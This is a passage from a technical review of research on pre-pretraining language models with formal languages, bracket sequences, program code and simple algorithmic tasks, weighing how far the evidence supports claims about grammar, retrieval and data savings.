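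McCoy and Griffiths describe the result as a Bayesian prior, a built-in preference for simple rules. Two later papers dispute this. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) found that meta-learning on one formal language can help as much as on 5,000, if that language rewards a useful mechanism such as a counter. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method only gives the network favourable starting weights. After training on 1,000 strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 of each letter, although an LSTM can in principle count exactly. Longer training made it worse at predicting new strings.

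The same distinction applies to pre-pretraining, which also changes only the starting weights. A model that begins text training with a useful counter or lookup will learn faster, but it won't necessarily have a lasting preference for certain kinds of rules.

### The expressivity hypothesis

Hu and colleagues proposed that the best data for pre-pretraining lie where the two classifications overlap. According to their expressivity hypothesis, a helpful formal language should have hierarchical structure, like natural language, and should also be definable in C-RASP, so that a transformer can learn it reliably. They chose four languages to cover the possible combinations:

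| | Context-free | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Inside C-RASP | 1-Dyck | k-Shuffle Dyck |
| Outside C-RASP but inside FO(M) | k-Dyck | ww |

They trained 160-million-parameter models on each language for 500 to 4,000 steps, using 64 types of bracket, and then on web text for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. The table gives the results at the best duration for each language. The third column is the marginal rate of substitution.

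| First phase | Loss on text | Text steps replaced | BLiMP | Verbatim retrieval (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Held-out web text | 3.754 | 6.65 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.01 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| ww | 3.792 | −0.25 | 71.4% | 3.341 |

k-Shuffle Dyck did best on loss and retrieval, as the hypothesis predicts. It even did better than a first phase of web text, although restarting the optimizer may have put that control at a disadvantage. The copy language did not lower the loss at any duration.

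For the three bracket languages, the loss on text fell as the first phase grew longer, reached a minimum and then rose again. The minimum for k-Shuffle Dyck came at 500 steps, the shortest duration in the experiment, and the minimum for k-Dyck came at about 1,000. One plausible reason for the rise is that the network keeps adapting to details of the brackets that are useless elsewhere, and text training then has to undo this.

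The results support the hypothesis less firmly than the ranking suggests. k-Dyck is outside C-RASP, but its loss is only 0.002 higher than that of k-Shuffle Dyck, and the reported margins of error are around 0.015. k-Dyck also did better than 1-Dyck, which is inside C-RASP. k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck differ most clearly in speed. Each replaced about 3,600 steps of text, but k-Dyck took twice as many steps to do it. This fits the idea that transformers learn languages in C-RASP more easily, but it does not show that they learn less from other languages in the end. ww is also outside C-RASP, but it has no hierarchy either, so its failure could be due to either property.

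The number of bracket types may also matter. When Hu and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 types in k-Shuffle Dyck, 128 worked best on every measure. They had chosen 64 for the main comparison, so the table may understate how well k-Shuffle Dyck can work.

They also repeated the experiment with a model of 1 billion parameters. Without pre-pretraining, the model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. With a first phase on k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, 33% fewer, including about 30 million tokens of brackets. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. However, 1.63 billion tokens is less than two per parameter, so the result shows only that the model learned faster early in training, not that it would have stayed ahead in a full-length run.

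### What carries over from brackets

As described earlier, imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that copied only its short-range patterns did worse than the original. A program that copies runs of three chooses each bracket based only on the two before it, so it cannot ensure that a bracket from 50 tokens ago will close. A model predicts the original data better if it keeps track of such brackets, and this seems to account for the difference.

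Hu and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that carries the benefit, using a pruning test:

1. They trained a model on k-Shuffle Dyck.
2. They searched for the half of its attention heads that it could lose with the least damage to its predictions of brackets. The other half are the "bracket heads".
3. They trained the complete model on text.
4. In the text-trained model, they replaced the output of every head outside the bracket heads with its average value, which removes whatever information it carried.
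5. They compared this model with versions that kept a random half of the heads, and with one that kept only the heads outside the bracket set.

The model that kept its bracket heads had a lower loss on text and a higher BLiMP score than the others, and these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. It did not match the complete network, so the other heads also contribute.

This is good evidence that the network reuses parts it formed on brackets. It would be stronger with a comparison to heads selected after a first phase on random tokens, since some heads might be important for text regardless of what the model learned first. The test also doesn't show what the bracket heads do when the model processes English. They might track grammatical structure or do something more general, such as finding a relevant earlier token.

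Hu and colleagues believe the bracket heads mostly handle syntax. When they removed the other heads, scores fell most on BLiMP items about morphology, or the forms of words, and less on items about syntax and meaning. But pre-pretraining had also improved the model's handling of morphology, so the benefit went beyond syntax.

The detailed BLiMP scores make the link to grammar less clear. The largest gain, from 51.7% to 58.3%, was on words such as "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts, as in "Only Bill would ever complain". The copy language, which has no nesting, also raised this score, to 56.8%. After k-Shuffle Dyck, the score fell from 70.5% to 68.9% on questions and similar sentences that link a word such as "who" to a distant position, even though practice with distant links might have been expected to help most there.

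k-Shuffle Dyck raised the overall BLiMP score by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the baseline's margin of error of 1.1 points. The improvement in verbatim retrieval was about eight times the larger of the two margins of error. So the evidence that brackets help a model repeat a list was much stronger from the start than the evidence that they teach it grammar.

### Brackets with signposts

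Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, asked whether data closer to human grammar would work better. The title refers to Chomsky's proposal that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Their data, called MP-Struct, are outlines of sentences without the words, based on a theory of syntax known as the Minimalist Program. The generator does three things:

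- It combines parts of speech into phrases and puts phrases inside larger ones.
- It makes the subject and the verb agree in number.
- It moves some phrases towards the front, as English does in questions, and leaves a marker in the original position.

The output is a sequence of brackets and labels such as "noun", "plural" and "trace".

They used a 1-billion-parameter model, with 500 steps of pre-pretraining and 25,000 steps on web text. The saving is the gain in token efficiency, averaged over three runs:

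| First phase | Saving | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.8% |
| Random tokens | None | 76.1% |
| 1-Dyck | None | 75.9% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 29% | 76.4% |
| MP-Struct | 29% | 75.5% |
| MP-Struct Core | 31% | 76.4% |

MP-Struct, the data most like English syntax, saved only as much text as k-Shuffle Dyck, and its score on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgments, was slightly below the baseline. This counts somewhat against the idea that brackets help by teaching grammar. Mita and colleagues conclude that the bias mainly speeds up learning and does little to improve the model's final grammar.

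The challenge to the expressivity hypothesis comes from MP-Struct Core, a simplified version that places special marker tokens beside the brackets. In k-Shuffle Dyck, a closing bracket can have several possible partners. For example, the final bracket in "( [ ( ] )" could close either opening round bracket. Mita and colleagues argue that the markers in MP-Struct Core, which show the start of a clause, the place where subject and verb agree, and the verb phrase, make the right partner easier to find. In a separate comparison, a random mixture of the same kinds of bracket without markers led to a higher loss on text.

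The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In k-Shuffle Dyck, a model can make the best possible predictions by keeping a count of each bracket type. It never has to decide which of two round brackets is being closed, so this ambiguity cannot make the brackets harder to predict. If signposts help, it may be because they encourage the model to look up a particular earlier token instead of counting, and lookup may be more useful for text. The signposts also enlarge the vocabulary and change how predictable the sequences are, and Mita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects.

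They also argue that MP-Struct Core is outside C-RASP, because its rules require a signpost to stand immediately before its bracket. Checking this means relating two positions, and C-RASP can test only one position at a time. If they are right, a language can be outside C-RASP and still transfer at least as well as k-Shuffle Dyck. The evidence that MP-Struct Core transfers better is weak, since the savings of 31% and 29% have margins of error of about 6 points.

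A language outside C-RASP for this reason also may not be difficult to learn. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* defines a wider version of C-RASP that allows relations between nearby positions, and proves a similar guarantee for it. The rule about signposts is such a relation. The published algorithm for MP-Struct Core also builds short clauses one at a time from a small set of options and then joins them, so a program could check each clause by looking back a limited distance. The language therefore probably belongs to the wider version. If so, MP-Struct Core contradicts the hypothesis as worded, but not the underlying idea that a transformer should be able to learn the language reliably.

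The clearest sign that MP-Struct teaches something specific to language comes from Mita and colleagues' test on English with the tokens of each sentence reversed. A model first trained on k-Shuffle Dyck learned reversed English about as well as normal English, but a model first trained on MP-Struct did noticeably worse on the reversed version. MP-Struct always moves phrases to the left, so the model may have learned to expect links that run in one direction. Mita and colleagues also tried shuffling words within short stretches and placing markers a fixed number of words after the verb, but neither change produced a clear difference between the models.

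### What the hypothesis still explains

The expressivity hypothesis is still a useful guide for choosing data. Hu and colleagues used it to choose k-Shuffle Dyck, which gave better loss and retrieval than their other formal languages, and Mita and colleagues later got a similar saving with it. The hypothesis also offers a reason why k-Shuffle Dyck needs less training than k-Dyck, since counting is easier for a transformer than remembering an exact order.

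But neither of its two conditions reliably predicts how much a language helps. 1-Dyck satisfies both, yet it gave only a modest gain in the smaller model and none in Mita and colleagues' larger one. k-Dyck and MP-Struct Core both appear to be outside C-RASP, yet they matched k-Shuffle Dyck or came close. The successful languages all have several types of link, often over some distance, and a transformer can learn to predict these languages within about a thousand steps. That description fits the results better than either formal classification, but it is less precise and was written after the results were known.

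Researchers took these experiments to support a stronger claim, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call the "grammatical prior". The claim is that brackets teach a model to expect nested and linked structure, and that this expectation helps it learn the grammar of natural language. The pruning test and the small gains on BLiMP are consistent with this. But Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from better retrieval, and Fittschen and colleagues note that a replication found the gain inconsistent across model sizes and languages. If the grammatical prior is real, the first phases that help most with text should also improve grammar most, including in larger models that train for longer.

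## Program code

Program code has the strict nesting of a formal language, but people write it for a purpose and use a lot of English in it. In the 2020 experiment with LSTMs, training on Java prepared a network for Spanish better than training on any other source that wasn't a human language. Code is already a large part of ordinary training data. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that its share rose from 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3.

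Most experiments on code differ from pre-pretraining. Researchers usually mix code with text throughout training, or spend half of training on code. They also keep the embeddings, so the model retains whatever it learns about English words from the code.

### What a program contains

This short program calculates the price of several tickets:

```
price = 12    # cost of one ticket in euros
count = 3
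if count > 2:
    price = price - 2
total = price * count
```

The indented line sits inside the condition above it, as one bracket pair sits inside another. The value of "price" changes from 12 to 10, so anyone predicting the total has to use the later value, which gives 30. Each name also refers to exactly one variable, whereas a pronoun such as "it" can be ambiguous. But the comment and the names "price", "count" and "total" are ordinary English.

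Researchers can separate these ingredients by deleting the code's comments, replacing each name with an arbitrary string, or shuffling the names so that the grammar stays correct but the lines no longer refer to the right variables.

Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues made all three edits in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...* (2024). They trained small models from scratch on about 200 million tokens of one programming language or of English, then gave them logic problems whose answers were proved, disproved or unknown. Models trained on Python scored 34%, while those trained on either of two collections of web pages scored zero.

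Random guessing would score about a third, so this large gap is weaker evidence of an advantage for code than it seems. The sample outputs suggest that the web-trained models failed because they did not keep to the three allowed answers. Training on HTML, which mostly describes the layout of web pages and gives little practice with changing variables, led to a score of 33%. After fine-tuning on logic problems, the models trained on natural language did better than those trained on code.

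The edits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Deleting the comments lowered the Python score from 34% to 23%, and then randomizing or shuffling the names lowered it to zero. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that models learn something useful from the links between variables. But zero is far below the score from guessing, so these models had stopped giving valid answers. Random names also remove most of the remaining English, which the model needs to read the question.

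### How much code, and for which tasks

Larger studies varied the share of code. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models of 374 million parameters on different mixtures of text and code. In the compute-matched comparison, code replaced part of the text, so the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the additive comparison, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. Petty et al. also trained text-only models on the larger totals to check whether more text would have helped as much.

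Aryabumi and colleagues trained models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. More recently, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine data mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code.

| Study | Better with code | Worse with code |
|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | Turning sentences into logical formulas; arithmetic with large numbers, which peaked at 40–50% code when the total was fixed | Turning active sentences into passive ones; finding the shared part of related words; implied meanings; general knowledge |
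| Aryabumi and colleagues | Reasoning in English: 3.4% better at 25% code, with no sharp drop until after 75% | Factual knowledge: 3.4% worse at 25% code, 31% worse at 75% |
| *The Magic Correlations* | Science questions; social reasoning | Physical reasoning; some tests of whether one sentence follows from another |

Aryabumi and colleagues give percentages relative to the score of a text-only model. Their model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning and 86% lower on factual knowledge. The correlations in the 2026 study are based on few mixtures. With nine mixtures, the correlation of −0.53 between the share of code and scores on one inference test could easily arise by chance.

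Replacing text with code is expected to reduce a model's factual knowledge, but Petty and colleagues found the same kinds of loss in the additive comparison, where code is added without removing text. On the harder passive-sentence examples, text-only models trained on the same total amount of data did better than the models trained with code. Because the passive task tests grammar, this is some evidence against the idea that structured data give a model a head start in grammar.

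The gain on logical formulas is more specific. Given "A hedgehog ate the cake", the model has to write a formula that marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as what was eaten. The difficult test items put familiar phrases in positions where they never appeared during fine-tuning. On a simplified version of the task, the trend lines imply a rise of about 15 to 17 percentage points on these items as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%.

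Petty and colleagues found that training on more code made the models better at deciding which word belongs in which place. They also tested whether code had simply taught the models to close brackets, which formulas and programs both use, but more code made almost no difference to how often the brackets balanced.

Across a broad set of multiple-choice tasks, training on code raised scores on some tasks and widened the spread of scores between tasks, but the change in the average was not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence that code helps with some tasks than that it makes models better in general, as is commonly claimed.

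The order of training also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues compared training on text alone with training on code for the first half and mostly text for the second, using a total of 400 billion tokens. Compared with text alone, starting on code improved reasoning by 8.8%, and starting on an equal mixture of code and text improved it by 8.2%. Keeping the equal mixture throughout improved it by only 3.2%. The ranking was the same for models with 2.8 billion parameters.

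However, 10% of the data in the later "text" stage was still code, so the gain doesn't come purely from better starting weights. The effect on knowledge is also uncertain. Starting on the equal mixture improved knowledge by 4.1% over text alone. Starting on code did worse than starting on the mixture, but the paper's figures for the gap are inconsistent. One comparison gives 21% and another implies about 4%.

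### Keeping track of things that change

One possible reason for these gains is that code gives a model practice at tracking state, meaning what is currently true after a series of changes. Researchers test this with stories about objects in boxes. In the example below, each variable holds the number of the box that contains the object:

| Sentence | Equivalent assignment | Box 1 now contains |
|---|---|---|
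| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1. | `apple = 0; peach = 1` | peach |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | `watch = 1` | peach, watch |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | `apple = 1` | apple, peach, watch |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. | `peach = None` | apple, watch |

In both columns, later lines override earlier ones, so a model that uses the first value of "apple" will get the answer wrong. Code may give stronger practice than stories because a program that uses an outdated value usually fails, while a reader can often follow a story without knowing where everything is.

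In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this with seven boxes and up to 12 operations. They compared published models with versions that the models' developers had trained further on code. Their main measure covers only boxes whose contents had changed, because a model can answer questions about the others by copying the first description.

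Code training clearly helped the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters and the DeepSeek model with 7 billion, but it did little for the 7-billion Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 8B. On boxes whose contents had changed, the 7-billion Llama, with or without code training, did no better than a random choice among the objects mentioned with that box. The amount of code may explain why DeepSeek gained more than the Llama of the same size. DeepSeek's code version was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens, compared with 500 billion for Llama's.

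The comparison cannot separate the effect of code from the effect of longer training, because the code versions were trained for longer than the originals and Kim and colleagues had no models trained on the same amount of extra text. Additional mathematics did not help consistently, which suggests that more structured data is not enough. For example, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on changed boxes after code training and 47.9% after further training on mathematics. But some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, and two of the four mathematical models had already been trained on code.

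Language models may not need to train on much code to track entities in ordinary stories. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories about people tidying their rooms, then compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. A model with 410 million parameters, far smaller than those that succeeded on the boxes task, reached human level, which was 79% on a similar two-choice test. Its training data were mostly natural language but included some code, so the result doesn't show that tracking can develop without any code.

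The two tests also require different answers. In the notation above, the model must give the value of "apple" in the stories, but every object whose value is 1 in the boxes task. In the published stories, a model can answer by finding the last sentence that mentions the object's move. In several examples, the wrong continuation even names a place that the story has not mentioned. Besides being more natural, the stories may therefore require less tracking than the boxes task.

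Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama solves the boxes task. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. Just before the answer, probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%).

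The model therefore seems to collect the relevant information from the earlier text all at once, once the question is clear, rather than keep a complete, updated list of boxes as a computer running the program would. The probes also did not show it working through the changes one by one from layer to layer.

This method can fail. When an operation removes an object, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not just in the box it left, which could cause an error if the object is later put back. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of failure and confirmed them in the model's answers. So code training can improve scores on state tracking without teaching a model to update state step by step. The skill that transfers from code may be closer to finding the right earlier words. Tang and colleagues did not trace how the method developed during training,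 so it isn't clear how much of it came from code.

### Putting steps together

Programs also build long procedures from short steps, and learning this could help a model with arithmetic or reasoning even when no variable changes. The gain on logical formulas fits this explanation, since those items require combining familiar parts in new ways.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 5 million training documents had most affected the answers of two trained models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which approximate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had been given more weight in training.

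For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they almost never did. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned a method from it. For most slope questions, code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope ranked near the very top in influence.

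For mathematical questions, code was heavily overrepresented both among the documents that most increased the probability of the models' reasoning and among those that most decreased it. This supports the idea that models learn procedures from code, but it does not show that adding code always helps.

*Programming by Backprop* provides a more direct test. In it, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to carry out a program after seeing only its source code in training. They fine-tuned existing models in two stages:

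1. They trained the model on 100 short arithmetic programs, together with examples of inputs and outputs.
2. They trained it on the source code of 100 new programs, without any examples.

They then asked for the results of the new programs by name, without showing the code. A 14-billion-parameter model got 37% right. Either stage alone gave little or no success, so the model has to learn how code relates to its results before it can learn enough from source code alone. After the first stage, one program's source code was as useful as up to 100 worked examples.

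Models learned the programs better from code than from equivalent descriptions in English, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that this is because English is more ambiguous, or because earlier training had already made the models better at learning from code. The models had limited success combining two programs they had learned separately, and only the largest model, GPT-4o, had any success without writing out intermediate steps.

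This shows that models can learn a procedure from code, but not that the skill improves their performance on unrelated tasks in English. The models had also already been trained on a great deal of code and text. Cook and colleagues warn that instructions in training data could lead to unintended behaviour later. This mechanism differs from the one behind the changes in behaviour that follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

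Practice with the steps of a program can help a model outside programming only if the model represents those steps in a form it can reuse. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that coding models represent what a program does, the language it uses and the strategy it follows as separate components that they can recombine. Fine-tuning on invented algorithms written only in Python also improved performance in other programming languages. In a small artificial setting, next-token prediction alone produced such components when different data sources shared a mechanism. The same could happen between code and English, but Python is much more similar to other programming languages than to English.

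### More good text

The simplest explanation is that code files contain a lot of careful writing. Comments and documentation describe what each piece of code does, often right beside it. Petty and colleagues left the comments in and suggest that this pairing may matter for tasks outside programming. Aryabumi and colleagues did not test a variant without comments either, so neither study can measure how much of the gain comes from English.

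Aryabumi and colleagues varied the quality of the code. Their baseline models were trained only on code from the web. Replacing 10% of that code with formally verified solutions to Python problems improved reasoning in English by 9%. Replacing 15% with material such as programming discussions and notebooks, which contain much more prose, improved it by 6.3%.

The second result fits the idea that good text matters. The first could mean that carefully written material helps whatever its form, or that correct programs give better practice with steps and variables. The advantage shrank to about 2% after a further stage of training on mostly text, so a large gain in a model trained only on code may be a poor guide to the gain in a model that is then trained on billions of words.

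*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive study of which features of code matter, with 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Disrupting the code's structure, for instance by removing all spaces and line breaks, generally hurt performance more than renaming variables or changing comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Models performed well even when fine-tuned on code with deliberately misleading comments.

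Pseudocode and flowcharts, which keep the order of the steps but drop the exact syntax, often worked as well as real code on tasks other than programming. Numbered instructions in plain English generally did worst, although they described the same procedures. These results count against the idea that code helps mainly because of the prose in it, and suggest that an explicit layout of steps and branches is useful in itself. But these models had already trained on ordinary code, including comments. They may have needed the comments to learn what code means, and no longer needed them by the time Waheed and colleagues removed them.

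## Simple algorithms: copying, sorting, removing duplicates and keeping a stack

Code and brackets exercise several skills at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helps a model later. Simple algorithms let researchers train one operation at a time. A program writes a random list of tokens, a separator, and the result of a fixed operation on the list, and the model learns to predict the result. Jiang and colleagues used seven such operations:

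| Task | Input | Output | What the model must find at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | The token after the one it has just copied |
| Reverse | 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 | The token before the one it has just copied |
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 | The smallest number it has not yet written |
| Set | 1 2 2 | 1 2 | The next token that is not already in the output |
| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 | The same, across two lists |
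| Delete | 1 2 3, without 2 | 1 3 | The next token that is not the forbidden one |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P | 2 1 | The next number down in the pile |

In Stack, each number goes on top of a pile, and P removes the top number. After "1 2 3 P" the pile holds 1 and 2, and the model lists them from the top down.

The loss counts only the output tokens. Because the input determines the output, a model that has learned the algorithm can predict every token with certainty. Even the best possible model can't do this for bracket sequences, because whether the next bracket opens or closes is random.

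Some of these tasks are harder than they look. An induction circuit can handle Identity as long as no token repeats. But in "4 7 4 9", either 7 or 9 can follow a 4, so a model that has just copied a 4 must also track its position in the list. For Set and Union, it must track its position and check each candidate against the output so far. For Stack, it must pair each P with the latest number still on the stack, the same rule that nested brackets follow.

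A model's success on a task does not show which method it learned. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied very small transformers that sort lists of numbers. As its title indicates, they learn two methods, and only one works on lists of lengths they weren't trained on.

### Where the tasks came from

*LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) is an early version designed for mathematical reasoning. A program generates a rule such as "A\*A+B=C", a set of substitutions for A, B and C, and the string that results. The model is given two of the three and predicts the missing one. Two hours of this training on one graphics processor raised accuracy at filling in steps of formal proofs from 20.4% to 26.9%.

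The 2022 study by Wu and colleagues then tried 18 simpler functions, including Set, which removes duplicates, and Identity, which copies its input. Pretraining on Set gave 65% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text, almost as much as the 67% from the LIME tasks, and Identity gave 46%. So the logical content of LIME contributed little on these tests. However, 10,000 steps on Wikipedia gave 77%, more than the same number of steps on Set, and the researchers saw no evidence that synthetic tasks use compute more efficiently than text.

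### Different data, different skills

Jiang and colleagues first tested tiny transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained each model on one kind of procedural data and then on one of five test tasks. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues had published most of these results a year earlier in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025).

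One test, known as needle in a haystack, measures recall. The model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, such as "A 7 B 2 C 9", then sees one marker again and must give its value. Two others are adding five-digit numbers and adding ten-digit numbers with the digits reversed, which is easier because the model can carry from one digit to the next as it writes. The last two are multiplying five-digit numbers and sorting ten numbers. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

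| First phase | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Multiplication | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 59 | 76 | 43 | 83 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98 | 53 | 36 | 47 | 56 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 97 | 88 | 84 | 39 | 96 |
| Crossing brackets, 8 types | 10 | 68 | 90 | 37 | 84 |
| Identity | 19 | 55 | 43 | 47 | 20 |
| Set | 19 | 53 | 45 | 44 | 94 |
| Union | 10 | 49 | 51 | 64 | 17 |
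| Delete | 53 | 61 | 40 | 62 | 20 |
| Stack | 55 | 62 | 35 | 47 | 21 |
| Best data for each test, shuffled | 10 | 52 | 65 | 48 | 70 |

No single source helps with every task. Nested brackets raised recall from 11% to 98%, while Union improved multiplication the most. An elementary cellular automaton, a row of ones and zeros updated by a fixed rule, gave the best result on reversed addition, 91%. But a gain of 15 points on that test is weak evidence, because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the baseline.

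Training on these data first hurts as often as it helps. Starting with Identity cuts sorting accuracy from 83% to 20%, so these data do not simply make a network easier to train.

The last row gives the scores for the control described earlier, in which Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence. The models scored below the baseline on every test except multiplication, though only by a point on recall.

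Nested brackets probably help recall more than crossing ones because they give practice in looking up an earlier token, not just counting. Yet in Hu and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models, crossing brackets improved verbatim retrieval more than nested ones did. Results from a tiny network may therefore not reliably predict which data will help a larger one.

The first phase in these experiments was also long, lasting a million steps for brackets compared with 10,000 on the test task. The results show that a network can reuse structure from one task in another, but not that this is an efficient way to teach recall.

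### Savings on text, code and mathematics

For larger models, Jiang and colleagues chose Union, Sort and Set, which had done best in trials on Wikipedia text and Java code. They trained each model, with about 124 million parameters, on one of these tasks, gave it new random embeddings, and then trained it on web text, code with comments, or mathematics questions. About 2 million procedural tokens, equal to 0.1 to 0.3% of the later training data, were enough to improve on the baseline in all three domains.

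They also measured how much of the later data a model could do without and still match the baseline:

| Later data | Model | Procedural tokens | Share of later data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 655 million tokens | Small | 2.1 million (0.3%) | 55% |
| Code, 1 billion tokens | Small | 2.1 million (0.2%) | 67% |
| Mathematics, 1.6 billion tokens | Small | 10.4 million (0.6%) | 86% |
| Web text, 6.6 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters | 82 million (1.2%) | 66% |
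| Code, 10.5 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters | 82 million (0.8%) | 75% |

The small models show the largest savings. The saving on web text falls from 45% in the small models to 34% at 1.3 billion parameters, even though procedural data make up four times as large a share at that size. The larger models used only the Union task, so another task might have done better. They also trained on five to eight tokens per parameter, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leading models train on much more.

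As with music and brackets, a modest drop in perplexity corresponds to a large saving in data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, Union lowered perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code.

Accuracy after fine-tuning on Python code completion also rose, from 60.5% to 62.1%. On a set of short programming problems, the small baseline model solved none in up to 80 attempts per problem, while the model with a procedural first phase solved a few.

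The most surprising gain is in grammar. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 75.5% on BLiMP after training on Union, against 73.2% without it. Neither score has a margin of error, but the 2.3-point gain is larger than the 0.8 points that Hu and colleagues measured after training a smaller model on crossing brackets. Union has no nesting and nothing that resembles a sentence, so if it can raise BLiMP scores, a similar rise after training on brackets is not good evidence that the model learned about hierarchy.

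Two design choices may have favoured the procedural models. Jiang and colleagues searched over sequence lengths and numbers of steps for each procedural task, while the baseline followed an existing recipe, so some of the advantage may come from picking the best of many runs. They also trained on text without a warm-up, the usual period in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Large early steps can damage a network with random weights, and a model already trained on Union may be less vulnerable to them.

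The choice of task seems risky, too. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Set seriously harmed a 3-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues found that Set and Union helped most when the model had learned them only moderately well, and that more training on them made its later results on text worse. Sort kept helping as the model got better at it.

### Keeping only some of the layers

To find out which part of the network carries the benefit, Jiang and colleagues used selective transfer. They kept the trained weights of either the attention layers or the MLP layers, put random weights in the rest, and then trained the whole model on the next task. In the tiny models, the accuracy on recall was:

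| First phase | All weights | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98% | 12% | 9% |
| Identity | 19% | 99% | 7% |
| Reverse | 33% | 99% | 7% |
| Stack | 55% | 99% | 7% |
| Delete | 53% | 92% | 8% |
| Set | 19% | 89% | 8% |

For every task except brackets, the attention layers alone do far better than the complete model. This makes sense for Identity, because copying a list and answering the query both involve finding an earlier token and reading the one after it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the attention layers hold something reusable and that the MLP layers hold details of the first task that get in the way.

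Some of the damage may come from the initial embeddings and not from the MLP layers. As Shinnick and colleagues describe the method, the attention-only model starts with random embeddings. When the two vocabularies do not match, the complete model instead starts with the same average vector for every token, so the embeddings do not distinguish tokens at first. A run that kept all the layers but used random embeddings would separate the two effects.

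That problem does not arise in the larger models, where every run began the second phase with random embeddings. There the best choice depended on the domain:

- **Java code without comments:** keeping only the attention layers gave the lowest perplexity and the most accurate code completion.
- **Wikipedia and web text:** keeping only the MLP layers worked best. On web text, it let the small model match the baseline with 42% of the data, compared with 55% when all the layers carried over. It also gave the highest BLiMP score.
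- **Code with comments and mathematics questions:** keeping all the layers worked best overall, perhaps because these data mix prose with formal structure.

The result for prose is puzzling because sorting and removing duplicates depend on moving information between positions, which attention does, yet the part of the model that helps with prose works on each position separately. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit from automata came from attention. If training on these tasks helped with text mainly by improving the model's ability to find and copy earlier words, we would expect the attention layers to matter more than they do here.

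### Sharper attention and better-scaled weights

Jiang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gains. One is that procedural training merely makes attention sharper, so that each head concentrates on a few tokens. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes to token i. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about two tokens, and 3.0 to attention spread evenly over about 20.

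In a model trained on Stack and then on recall, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 and the other three were near 3.0. Carrying over only the three heads with the lowest entropy gave as much benefit as carrying over the full attention layers, and sometimes more. Carrying over the three with the highest entropy gave no benefit.

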